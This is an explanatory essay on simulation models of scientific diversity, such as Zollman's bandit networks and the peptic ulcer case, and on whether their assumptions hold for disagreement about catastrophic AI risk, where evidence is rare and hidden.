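# Where AI risk breaks the assumptions of simulation models of scientific diversity

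## What do simulation models of scientific diversity recommend, and what do they assume?

Simulation models of scientific diversity are computer models of research communities in which artificial researchers try out rival ideas, see some of one another's results and revise their beliefs. The modeller then counts how often the group settles on the best idea. Philosophers of science took up the method in the 2000s, borrowing from economics, sociology and evolutionary biology. Its best-known result is that a community can do better when its members hold different views for a while and are slow to influence one another.

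People who work on AI risk sometimes reason about their own field in much the same way. They disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable harm that ends or permanently damages later chances to learn. Some of them like having optimists and pessimists in separate organisations with separate assumptions, because a single shared view might be wrong in a way its holders would not notice. The simulation models seem to support this, but how much they do depends on their assumptions, which the modellers chose with medical trials and laboratory science in mind.

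### The ulcer story

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose simulations started much of this work. In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. A rival theory that blamed stomach acid appeared at almost the same time, and according to Zollman both theories remained viable until the middle of the twentieth century. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Researchers dropped the bacterial theory and worked on acid for the next two or three decades.

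Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, very poorly. A silver stain would have shown it, but doctors used silver mainly on nerve tissue. Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall met so much disbelief that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

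In Zollman's view, nobody in this story behaved badly. Palmer was careful, and it was reasonable for doctors to trust a large study over a few scattered reports that contradicted it. The problem was that everyone read the same study and drew the same conclusion at once, so hardly anyone was left to produce the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

The ulcer case illustrates well how too much communication could harm a research community, but it is rather weak evidence that this happens. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory by then. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their findings. Cutting the vagus nerve, an operation that reduces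 acid, seemed to work. Many doctors were weighing acid, stress and constitution together and did not see themselves as choosing between two theories. Palmer even cited a paper that contained a warning about his staining method. Radomski and colleagues infer that the case does not show harm from too much communication, and they doubt that anyone will easily find a historical case that does.

### Zollman's bandit model

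Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* illustrates the worry with four medical researchers, A to D, who have an established treatment and a new one. Their priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence, that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they test it, while A and B stay with the old one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests happen to give a result slightly against it, one that has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

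The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis, is then 2 to 3 for one test and 4 to 9 for both. Everyone who hears of both tests multiplies their odds by 4/9. D, the most hopeful, falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and the others end at 0.32, 0.30 and 0.18. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is worth trying, and using the old one yields no information about it, so nobody will ever find out whether it is better. The chance of two unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had not heard about C's test, D would have been at about 0.56 and run another test.

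Situations like this are called bandit problems, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown success rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a bandit model of science, each machine, or arm, stands for a theory, method or treatment, and the payoff is the result a researcher gets from trying it. The 2007 model has one arm whose success rate everybody already knows, like the old treatment. In Zollman's 2010 version, both success rates are unknown.

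1. Two methods have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. The researchers do not know these numbers.
2. Each researcher starts with a prior about each method. The prior takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The program picks both at random between 0 and 4.
3. In every round each researcher takes the method with the higher expected success rate, which is α/(α + β), and applies it 1,000 times. The result is a number of wins out of 1,000.
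4. Each researcher sees their own result and the results of their neighbours in a communication network.
5. For every result they see, researchers add the wins to α and the losses to β for the method in question. Then the next round begins.
6. After 10,000 rounds the program checks whether every researcher has settled on the method with the rate of 0.5. Anything else counts as failure.

A researcher can get stuck using the worse of two methods. Suppose she starts with α = 3 and β = 1 for the worse method, an expected success rate of 0.75, and α = 1 and β = 3 for the better one, an expected rate of 0.25. She tries the worse method and gets 499 wins in 1,000 trials, which is its true average. Her α and β for it are now both 502, so she expects a rate of 0.5. This is still higher than 0.25, so she continues with the worse method. If no neighbour uses the better method, her mistaken estimate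 of 0.25 will never change. Even if a neighbour does use it and reports a typical 500 wins, her α and β for it become 501 and 503, an expected rate of 0.499, and she still prefers the worse method.

The two methods are deliberately hard to tell apart. On average they differ by one win in 1,000, but chance typically moves a round's result up or down by about 16 wins. A lone researcher would need around 2,000 rounds on each method before the difference reached twice its statistical error.

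The researchers in Zollman's model are also short-sighted and never try the method that looks worse just to learn about it. He defends this assumption on the grounds that it resembles how scientists choose their methods, that present success helps scientists' careers, and that a researcher who can watch colleagues has a reason to let them try the less promising method. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had earlier relied on rewards for discovery to spread scientists across approaches, but Zollman's bandit model does not include such rewards.

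Zollman compared three networks that differ in who sees whose results. In a complete network, everyone sees all results. In a cycle, each researcher sees only their own results and those of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one more researcher in the middle, who exchanges results with everybody. Groups in a cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network. Zollman warns against reading much into the size of the differences, because it depends on the success rates he chose, but the order stayed the same. He also simulated every possible network of up to six researchers. On average, members of networks with a smaller share of the possible links ended up with the better method more often.

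The reason is the same as in the story of A to D, where the new treatment was abandoned. In a complete network, everyone sees an unlucky run of results for the better method at the same time, and its users give it up together. No one then produces any more results about it. In a cycle, only nearby researchers see the bad results at first, so those further round the circle continue with the method and may get luckier. Zollman measured this effect in the 2007 model by comparing complete groups of six with the most reliable network of that size. After a disappointing result, about four times as many researchers switched methods in the complete groups. When only one researcher still used the new method, that researcher was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete groups.

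Transient diversity protects the community. Its members try different things for long enough to prevent an early error, and then come to agree. This slows the community down. In the 2007 simulations, when complete networks reached the truth, they did so much sooner than cycles. Among the networks of six, the chance of success ranged from about 0.8 to 0.9, while the average time to success ranged from roughly 200 to 1,400 rounds, so a small gain in reliability could mean a very long wait. Zollman does not say which to prefer. Sparse communication is better when the answer must be right however long it takes, and more communication is better when time is short.

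The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) calls the harm from dense communication the "Zollman effect" and says it holds mainly for difficult problems. It also reports that the effect can reverse when diversity has another source. A fully connected community can do better than a sparsely connected one if researchers occasionally get information about the method they are not using, or hesitate before abandoning their own. The models thus recommend preserving diversity for a time, and limiting communication is only one way to do that.

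### Stubborn researchers

Another way is to make researchers stubborn. The priors described above are weak, because α and β add up to 8 at most and the first 1,000 attempts outweigh them. Zollman later let α and β each range up to 7,000. Take a researcher with α = 6,000 and β = 2,000 for the worse method. She expects a success rate of 0.75, just like the researcher in the earlier example, but her belief has the weight of 8,000 past attempts. A round of 1,000 attempts with 499 wins lowers her estimate to about 0.72, while the same evidence lowered the earlier researcher's to 0.5.

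With priors like these, the ranking of the networks reverses as the upper limit on α and β rises. The cycle still performs best up to a limit of about 1,000. Near 3,000, the three networks perform almost equally, slightly below the best result at either extreme. At the highest values, the complete network performs far better than the others. Its members no longer drop a method after a few bad results, so sharing so much information does no harm, and it eventually provides enough evidence to convince even stubborn members.

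The cycle gets worse for the opposite reason. Its members start with strong convictions and see too little evidence to overcome them, and many groups are still divided after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts this as failure because no real science could hope to run that many rounds of experiments. Slow communication helps when people are flexible, and firm conviction helps when they share everything, but a community with both keeps its disagreement and never benefits from it. Zollman comments that, in the ulcer case, doctors who were both uninformed and dogmatic might still be arguing about bacteria and acid today.

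### Landscape models and the general principle

The other large family, landscape models, replaces the two arms with a great many possible solutions, each with a height that stands for its quality. Researchers move uphill, and the danger is that they all gather on a low hill from which every single step leads down. Huang (2023), in *Landscapes and Bandits*, contrasts the large, noise-free search space of a landscape with the small, very noisy one of a bandit problem, and points out that in a landscape model no one is ever mistaken about the value of a place they have reached. Recent work keeps this assumption. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 researchers whose strategies each consist of 20 yes-or-no decisions, where the value of each decision depends on nine others. Researchers sometimes copy their most successful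 neighbour. Otherwise they explore on their own or consult an AI tool, which in the basic version gives them the best performer's settings for the ten decisions that computers can help with. The tool reduced variety by about 25 per cent on average. Where those ten decisions depended heavily on the other ten, it brought little or no lasting gain and did harm when researchers used it often. The model still assumes that the tool always identifies the best performer and that researchers know immediately whether a suggested change is an improvement. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that their agents hold no beliefs that could misrepresent the landscape, and that in real science the harm from a misguided method may become visible only much later.

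Bandit and landscape models work very differently but lead to similar recommendations. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser, Pérez Velilla and colleagues (2024) reviewed both, together with models of organisational learning, cumulative invention and biological evolution. They conclude that anything that prolongs the variety of solutions in a group will tend to improve the solution it finally adopts, but also to delay it. Sparse networks, infrequent contact, copying errors and reluctance to give up one's own solution all have this effect. Mild distrust of outsiders does too, though strong distrust can leave groups with a poor answer or split them permanently.

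Experiments with people give this mixed support. In a 2008 study that Smaldino and colleagues discuss, partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones on problems with many local peaks. A large study in 2012 found the reverse. Its participants kept trying different things even though they could see what everyone else was doing, which the simple copying rules in most simulations do not allow for. Real researchers may need less protection from one another's influence than simulated ones do.

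### What the models take for granted

These results apply to diversity only under particular conditions, which we can state exactly for Zollman's bandit model.

1. Researchers observe payoffs. After each round they know how many of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, without delay and without any argument over what counts as success.
2. They draw repeatedly from a fixed distribution. The success rates stay at 0.5 and 0.499 through all 10,000 rounds, and no result affects the next one.
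3. No draw ends the game. The worst possible result is 0 wins out of 1,000, and the researcher who gets it chooses between the same two methods in the next round, as does everyone else.
4. Time is long. A group that needs 9,000 rounds to agree on the better method scores as well as a group that needs 90.
5. Beliefs decide which method a researcher tries, and therefore which evidence the community gathers. They never change how often a method succeeds.

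Zollman's 2007 model assumes that scientists learn from observed payoffs, which is easy to overlook as an assumption in a medical setting. Zollman lists it among the points that might worry a reader, but calls it "of little concern" because payoffs stand for the outcomes of experiments, and experiments have outcomes. That seems right for ulcers, seeds and laboratory techniques, but less clearly right for a claim about an event that has never happened, because a researcher who holds such a claim may have no payoff to observe.

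Zollman was more worried about the fixed distribution. In his 2010 paper he admits that past success can change the odds of future success. A theory might have a limited number of applications, so that each success leaves fewer to find, or one success might lead to others. These effects could cancel out, or the number of applications could be so large that the limit makes no difference. He assumes that "individual attempts at applications are independent and drawn from a common distribution", adds "I acknowledge the limitations of the assumption", and leaves the other cases to future research. The exceptions he considers are mild ones, in which the success rate changes a little as a theory matures. He does not discuss attempts that make further attempts impossible.

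The scoring also omits that possibility, because it depends only on the group's final state and not on its losses along the way. With Zollman's numbers this is harmless, since a community that uses the worse method for 5,000 rounds loses on average one success in every 1,000 attempts. Sparse communication looks good partly because mistakes do so little harm. If a single bad draw could do more harm than all later good draws could make up for, a modeller would have to count the losses along the way, and the published rankings don't show which network would then do best.

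The model's assumption about beliefs has two parts, both necessary. First, researchers' beliefs must influence what evidence they gather. If results about both methods arrived whatever the researchers did, there would be no danger of a community cutting itself off from the truth. Second, their beliefs must not affect the methods' success rates, or the community would have no stable truth to find. The second part is easy to accept in medicine, since *Helicobacter pylori* infected stomachs at the same rate whatever gastroenterologists thought of it.

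Smaldino and colleagues find that most models in the field also assume that the problem is defined well enough for people to compare solutions directly, that everyone agrees on which solution is better, and that everyone wants the same thing and shares information willingly. They note that real solutions usually involve trade-offs between short-term and long-term effects, some of which people can only guess at. They add that groups act on their conclusions, and that this can change conditions so that strategies that used to work no longer do.

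### The argument for keeping views on AI risk apart

In April 2025, the forum writer aog made a clear case for separation in *aog's Shortform*. aog praised Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, for building its own intellectual culture, and called for more "intellectual scenes" like it. aog uses "scene" to mean a group of people with a set of ideas that support one another, usually with a few central thinkers and often with shared offices or online spaces.

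aog describes several that already exist. One includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group Pause AI, whose members tend to think catastrophe likely and want to pause or stop AI development. Another includes the safety organisations Redwood Research and METR and the AI company Anthropic, and concentrates on practical safety techniques and on working with the companies that build AI. Epoch's scene expects slower progress and is more optimistic that people will be able to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

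The post does not mention bandit models, but its reasoning is similar to the reasoning behind them. The version of the argument below fills in the steps the post leaves out.

1. Many people take their views on AI risk from their social surroundings more than from independent reasoning, so their errors are likely to coincide.
2. A community that agrees too early stops working on the alternatives, and so stops producing the evidence that could correct it.
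3. People develop an unusual view better among others who share its background assumptions, because nobody there presses them to defer to outsiders.
4. Separate organisations provide such surroundings and so keep several views under development at once.
5. In time, results will show which of these views is right, and the organisations will see the results and accept them.
6. The better final answer is worth more than the community loses through delay and through the mistakes that organisations with wrong views make in the meantime.

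The conclusion is that optimists and pessimists about AI risk should, at least for a time, work in separate organisations that influence each other slowly.

Premises 1 and 3 come almost directly from aog, and premise 4 applies the idea of a scene to organisations. The bandit model shows that premise 2 holds in its own simplified setting. The post gives no argument for the remaining claims, that results will settle the matter and that the losses from waiting are acceptable. The models give no argument for them either, because they are built so that both are true. Every researcher sees the wins, and the scoring leaves out the losses.

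Commenters on the post questioned several of these steps. One objected that the claim about borrowed views is hard to disprove. Another pointed out that Epoch's ideas were mostly not new but a different combination of ideas from the older, more pessimistic scene, which suggests that ideas cross between scenes more freely than the picture of separate cultures implies. A third reported raising the prospect of fast progress at Epoch and meeting something closer to disgust than curiosity. Someone from Epoch replied that they had moved towards expecting faster progress some years before. These anecdotes do not settle how open any organisation is, but they address the relevant question of whether people in a separate group still respond to evidence from outside it.

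The most serious difficulty for premise 5 came from a reader who agreed with much of the post but cited the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre held that rival traditions of thought often have different standards for what counts as a good reason, which makes it very hard to judge between them. Such a conflict ends only when people learn to understand the rival tradition in its own terms, which takes unusual empathy and insight. In the bandit model, everyone agrees on what counts as a win. If optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about what a given result means, more results will not necessarily lead them to agree.

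In Zollman's simulations, disagreement persisted indefinitely when researchers had strong priors and communicated sparsely. Separate organisations reduce the flow of influence, and people who found or join an organisation because of its view of AI risk probably hold that view more firmly than most. Anyone who relies on the models to defend separation would therefore have to show either that the organisations influence each other more than they appear to, or that their members hold their views less firmly.

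### Research and action

The argument also conflates two kinds of diversity. Diversity of research is variety in the questions and methods that organisations study. Diversity of action is variety in whether organisations build, release or withhold frontier systems (AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far). The bandit model cannot separate the two, because pulling an arm is both research and action. For example, a doctor who prescribes the new drug both treats a patient and adds to what medicine knows about the drug.

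The models fit diversity of research fairly well. For example, one group might try to detect deception by examining an AI system's internal computations, and another by monitoring what the system does. Both can run their tests many times and publish the results. A method that fails takes up some months of its supporters' time and leaves everyone else free to continue. If the whole field chose one method because of an early lucky result, it could easily miss the better one. The fit is imperfect because a method that works on today's systems may fail on next year's. But the groups face much the same problem as the researchers in Zollman's model, and premises 1 to 4 give a decent reason to want several groups working on it.

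Diversity of action does not provide the hedge that a diversity of research programmes does. If three companies withhold a dangerous system and a fourth releases it, the system is released despite the restraint of the other three. The consequences fall on people who had no part in the decision, some of whom may have thought it a terrible one. Withholding also teaches little about what release would have done, much as the old treatment in the 2007 model teaches nothing about the new one. To learn by Zollman's method, somebody has to try the doubtful option. In the model, this helps the community because the worst that can follow is a poor result.

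In practice, the same organisation often both publishes research and builds AI systems. Anthropic, which aog places in the scene devoted to practical safety work, also builds frontier systems. According to aog, the ideas that shaped Epoch's research are also behind the start-up Mechanize, and one person complained in reply that a belief in slow progress lets people feel comfortable about building AI systems that do valuable work. Sorting, the process by which people with similar views end up in the same organisation, therefore gives the holders of each view a place to develop it and, when the organisation builds AI, a say over what gets built. An optimistic institute that only publishes adds a line of research that others can check. An optimistic company can add the same research, but if it also releases frontier systems, the pessimists have to live with that decision whether or not the company's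 results ever persuade them.

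## What happens in the models when results say little about which view is right?

As results become less informative, the case for diversity at first gets stronger. When one method is plainly better than another, researchers find this out however they communicate and whatever they believed at the start. When the difference is hard to see, diversity protects them from settling on the wrong method too early. But diversity only gives them more time to learn, and when results carry almost no information, they learn almost nothing in that time. Researchers then keep the views they started with, so disagreement that should have been temporary never ends.

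### When sparse communication helps

Zollman reported the same ranking of the networks whichever success rates he chose. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, checked this by running the 2007 model over a much wider range of settings. They varied the better arm's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the community size from 4 to 100, and the number of pulls per researcher per round from one to several thousand. For each setting, they ran at least 10,000 simulations and counted how often a complete network and a cycle settled on the better arm.

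With ten researchers and 1,000 pulls each per round, the cycle's advantage is less than 2 percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and zero from 0.525 upwards. Both networks then find the better arm almost every time, and the cycle takes longer. The advantage also shrinks with larger samples, because they rarely favour the worse arm, and with larger communities, because more people produce more data. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rate of 0.501, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in 100 per cent. Sparse communication therefore makes a real difference only if the theories are nearly equal, the samples small and the community small. The complete network never did better than the cycle in these runs, so some advantage may remain that is too small to detect.

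Rosenstock and colleagues found the same pattern in a later model, in which researchers sometimes try the arm that looks worse. Researchers who did so 5 per cent of the time did better in a cycle than in a complete network, while those who did so 35 per cent of the time did better in the complete network. Both differences faded as the better arm's payoff grew larger or less noisy. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed other parts of Zollman's model, including how scientists interact and assess theories, and found that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. Zollman (2025) accepts the main point in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, writing that the value of diverse behaviour "depends critically on the difficulty of the problem", because people can solve easy problems on their own.

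The advice to communicate less is odd because it tells researchers to share less data exactly when good data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to have stubborn or exploratory researchers, who keep investigating both theories even when one looks less promising, or to demand more data before the field accepts or rejects a theory. Everyone can then use all the data without giving up on a theory too early. Zollman's finding that the complete network did best when researchers had strong priors supports this view.

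As Zollman notes, though, individuals left to themselves may explore too little, because whoever tries the option that looks worse bears the expected loss while the whole group benefits from the information. A community might have to pay people to explore. Delaying some communication can also help. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of network research on group problem-solving, reports that networks that grow denser gradually can outperform any fixed structure, because members explore independently first and pool their findings later.

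For AI risk, all this favours funding work on unpopular hypotheses over reducing communication between organisations. AI risk may still be the kind of hard problem for which less communication helps, since the field is fairly small and evidence about catastrophe is scarce. But a problem can also be so hard that neither remedy achieves much.

### How learning slows

In the 2007 model, researchers know that the new arm's success rate is either 0.5 + *e* or 0.5 − *e*, and want to know which. Assuming it is 0.5 + *e*, we can calculate how much they learn from a single pull.

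1. A success has a likelihood ratio of (0.5 + *e*)/(0.5 − *e*) in favour of the truth. A failure has the inverse ratio.
2. Likelihood ratios multiply, so it is convenient to take their natural logarithms, which add up. The unit is the nat. For small *e*, a success adds about 4*e* nats and a failure subtracts the same amount.
3. Successes are more probable than failures by (0.5 + *e*) − (0.5 − *e*) = 2*e*.
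4. The average pull therefore adds about 2*e* × 4*e* = 8*e*² nats.

Learning is so slow on hard problems because the evidence in each pull scales with the square of *e*. Halving *e* divides that evidence by four, so learning takes four times as long.

To go from 50 to 99 per cent confidence, a researcher must raise her odds from 1 to 99, which adds the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6 nats, to her log odds. At *e* = 0.001, a round of 1,000 pulls adds 0.008 nats on average, so she needs about 570 rounds. This assumes that she keeps pulling the new arm, although in the model a run of bad luck could make her stop. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

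| Success rate of the new arm | Average evidence per 1,000 pulls | Rounds needed to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 5 nats | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.8 nats | 6 |
| 0.501 | 0.008 nats | 570 |
| 0.5005 | 0.002 nats | 2,300 |
| 0.5001 | 0.00008 nats | 57,000 |

The top row helps explain why Rosenstock and colleagues found no advantage at rates of 0.525 and above. At 0.525, one researcher typically learns enough in a single round to be almost certain, so the network has hardly any time to affect the outcome.

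The bottom row is the opposite case. At a rate of 0.5001, a lone researcher who pulled the new arm for 10,000 rounds, the full length of Zollman's 2010 simulations, would collect about 0.8 nats of evidence, and her confidence that the new arm is better would rise from 50 to roughly 69 per cent. As *e* approaches zero, she and everyone else keep the views they started with, so their diversity is permanent. It lasts even if all the researchers share their results with one another, because the results don't change anyone's view. Real people also copy one another's opinions, so they might come to agree anyway, but their agreement would not be evidence about which arm is better.

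In Zollman's model, not knowing which arm is better does little harm, because arms that are hard to tell apart are almost equally good. The closer they are in quality, the longer it takes to find the better one and the less it matters if scientists choose the wrong one.

### Rare disasters

Two views about a rare disaster can be hard to tell apart even when the stakes differ enormously between them. Suppose some people think an activity carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year, while others put it at 0.01 per cent. Assume for simplicity that the risk is constant, that the years are independent and that people survive a disaster to learn from it. The chance of at least one disaster over a century is then 63 per cent on the first view and about 1 per cent on the second.

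If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If it is 0.01 per cent, the probability is 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.905. After ten quiet years, someone who was 90 per cent confident in the higher risk would see their odds fall from 9:1 to about 8.1:1, which is 89 per cent. Someone who was 10 per cent confident in it would fall to 9 per cent. Both have seen the same events and updated correctly, but they are still 80 percentage points apart. It would take about 220 quiet years for the first person's confidence to fall to 50 per cent.

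The same arithmetic causes trouble in experiments. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials as (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. In the study's first analysis, the three lowest failure rates produced no failures. On a summary curve, the effect seemed to have disappeared, but the cause was too few trials.

If the risk really is 0.01 per cent, an average year adds about 0.0095 nats of evidence for that view. A round of 1,000 pulls in Zollman's very hard problem, where the rate is 0.501, adds 0.008 nats, so people learn about as much from a year of waiting as from one such round. Going from 50 to 99 per cent confidence in the lower risk would take about 480 years.

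If the risk is 1 per cent, the average evidence per year is higher, at about 0.036 nats, but it comes from rare disasters. A disaster multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the doubter's credence in the pessimists' view from 10 to 92 per cent. Until then, each quiet year moves everyone slightly in the wrong direction. Even if the pessimists are right, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first ten years will be quiet and make their view look slightly less likely.

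Adding researchers does not speed this up. Larger communities did well in the simulations because every member ran separate trials, but a quiet year is one observation no matter how many people watch it. Everyone also knows the year was quiet, so it hardly matters who communicates with whom.

Even where many separate trials are possible, running enough of them can be impractical. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that aerospace engineers treat a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per flight-hour as a target for their safety argument, not as a measured rate. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence from flight experience alone, they would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

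When evidence moves people so little, most of their disagreement comes from their priors. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, imagines someone who first hears of several possible threats to human survival and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being a major risk. Clear evidence would most likely reduce the worry about any one of them. Worry will therefore tend to fall for risks that are easy to study and stay the same for those that are hard to study. Garfinkel suggests this might largely explain why people who study existential risk worry so much about AI. He doesn't think it makes them irrational, since they can't rule out that better evidence would make them more worried.

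Garfinkel also observes that some people seem to start from a prior near 50 per cent and ask for evidence to lower it, while others, including himself, start low and want arguments to raise it. One reader thought that even 10 per cent was too high. The reader estimated that about 99 in 100 ideas that provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat" would turn out to be implausible, which would justify a starting figure of only about 2 per cent. Another quiet decade would do very little to settle this dispute over priors.

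### Researchers who read the same evidence differently

The believer and the doubter at least agree on what a quiet year shows. In Michelini and colleagues' (2023) bandit model, researchers disagree about what their results show. They want to know whether a hypothesis is true, and in the simulation it always is. Each experiment is a series of trials that come out as 1 or 0, and everyone sees every experiment. If the hypothesis is true, half the results are 1s. Researchers agree on how many 1s to expect if it is false, but they start with different ideas of how many to expect if it is true, so they assign different likelihood ratios to the same data.

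After each experiment, the researchers update their beliefs and then discuss how to read the evidence. They talk only to colleagues whose belief about the hypothesis and reading of the evidence are both close enough to their own. Each researcher adopts the average reading of this group, including their own, and uses it to reassess all past experiments.

Averaged over all the settings Michelini and colleagues tried, the community agreed on the truth in 78 per cent of runs. Most of the rest ended in polarisation, which they define as any outcome without full agreement. Polarisation became likely when the initial readings were widely spread and researchers listened only to people much like themselves. When every initial reading was within 20 percentage points of the correct one, the community almost always agreed on the truth.

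There was also a middle range in which larger experiments made polarisation more likely. In this range, researchers would talk only to colleagues whose readings differed from theirs by no more than a set limit, which was between 20 and 40 points. An example with three researchers shows why. If the hypothesis is true, the first expects 30 per cent of results to be 1s, the second expects 50 per cent, which is correct, and the third expects 70 per cent. If it is false, all three expect 60 per cent. Each starts with 50 per cent confidence in the hypothesis and will talk to anyone whose expectations are within 30 points of their own in both cases.

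Suppose they see 100 trials, of which 50 come out as 1. The researcher with the correct reading becomes almost 90 per cent confident that the hypothesis is true. For each of the other two, this result is much closer to what they expect if it is false, so their confidence drops below 1 per cent. Their views are now too far from hers for them to talk to her. They agree about the hypothesis, but their readings are 40 points apart, so they don't talk to each other either. Every further large experiment will make the split harder to reverse.

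If the researchers had seen only ten trials with five 1s, the one with the correct reading would be at 55 per cent and the other two at 34 per cent. The other two would still talk to her, and their readings would move from 30 and 70 to 40 and 60. If the next ten trials also gave five 1s, all three would be close enough to talk to one another, and they would all reach the correct reading of 50.

Michelini and colleagues suggest that researchers discuss what the evidence shows and treat disagreement among competent colleagues as a reason to be less confident. They don't conclude that scientists should run smaller studies. Discussion works well in their model partly because scientists' initial readings of the evidence are centred on the correct one. If a whole field misread its evidence in the same direction, discussion might lead it to agree on the mistake.

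Unlike Zollman's communities, this one can go wrong even though the evidence keeps coming and everyone sees all of it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives a similar mathematical result. The standard finding is that people who know how probable each signal is in each state of the world will eventually agree if they see enough signals. The paper shows that even a tiny uncertainty about those probabilities can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals.

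It is therefore important for optimists and pessimists about AI to discuss what a result would show before many results have come in. Once each side has interpreted years of evidence in its own way, it may find the other's interpretation too foolish to discuss. Separate organisations can have this discussion, but only if they seek one another out.

### When one payoff is visible and another is not

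A pull in Zollman's model has a single, visible result, but building a product has several results, which may not all be visible. For example, a company sees its revenue every quarter but may not know whether it has been running a small risk of disaster.

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, one commenter proposed a bandit problem with no visible payoff. There are two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never pays, and the player gives each a 10 per cent chance of paying. Pulling the lever does not reveal whether the machine has paid, so the player can learn only by making enquiries. One machine has a model number, so the player can ring the manufacturer and ask, but the other has no markings. Most likely, the player soon learns that the marked machine never pays and goes on giving the unmarked one a 10 per cent chance.

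The case for diversity of action is weaker when results provide little evidence about which view is right. In Zollman's models, a community needs someone to keep trying the doubtful option only because it learns from the results. That reason disappears if the results provide no evidence about the disputed payoff. Different organisations might still usefully pursue different enquiries, but they would learn nothing about that payoff by having some release systems that others would withhold.

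The usual case lies in between, with one payoff visible and another hidden. Suppose a company can build something quickly or cautiously. Building it quickly earns 10 units more per year but adds a yearly risk of a disaster that would cost 2,000 units. People disagree about whether that risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, so the expected cost is either 20 units a year or 0.2.

An optimist who gives the higher figure a 10 per cent chance expects to lose about 2.2 units a year to the risk, and so prefers the quick way. A pessimist who gives it a 90 per cent chance expects to lose 18 and prefers the cautious way. After ten quiet years, their estimates fall to 2.0 and 17.8. Both now know the revenue exactly, but neither has any reason to switch. The pessimist would switch only after more than 220 quiet years.

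The outcome is different if organisations copy whoever appears to be doing best. After ten years the quick company is 100 units ahead, and the cautious company cannot show that its restraint achieved anything, because a disaster that did not happen looks the same whether or not anyone prevented it. The cautious company may start to imitate the quick one, or investors may move their money, and soon everyone builds quickly. The community has then lost its diversity of action but learned little about safety, and its members may still disagree about the risk as much as before. A sparser network would delay the copying, but the delay would be unlikely to produce evidence that could show the cautious company was right.

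Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated a milder version of this problem. Their artificial scientists run experiments and fit theories to the results. The scientists can see how well a theory fits the data collected so far, but not how well it describes the whole simulated world. Across 2,301 simulations, theories fit the collected data better than they described the whole world, and this gap widened as the world became more complex. The gap appeared even when scientists did not learn from one another.

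Louis and Dubova then compared communities that differed in how strongly their members preferred to copy theories that looked successful. On average, stronger copying made theories look better but very slightly lowered their true quality. It improved the worst theories and clearly damaged the best. It also made predictions much more similar among scientists who studied the same part of the world. When an optimisation program adjusted the communities to make their theories look as good as possible, the result was strong copying and the most complex theories available, which made the theories' true performance worse.

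The improvement in the worst theories deserves some weight, because for safety, avoiding terrible ideas may matter more than finding brilliant ones. But the improvement depends on apparent success being a fair guide to real success. When theories were at their most complex, scientists choosing whom to copy did no better than chance at picking out good theories. If apparent success means revenue, there is no general reason to expect it to weed out dangerous methods.

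Organisations may also differ in which payoff they watch. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated two groups of eight researchers choosing between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance. In the simulation, the oxygen theory was correct. Both theories initially make the same prediction about how much gas a burning solid takes up, but they make different predictions about whether the solid gains or loses mass. One group observed only the gas and the other only the mass.

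When the groups shared only what they expected under each theory, those who watched the gas came to favour phlogiston and those who watched the mass favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. Organisations that watch different payoffs may also need to share their overall judgements, not just their predictions. Sharing support worked in the simulation because one group had seen the evidence that mattered. If nobody had been able to weigh the solid, it would only have drawn the researchers towards an average of their existing opinions.

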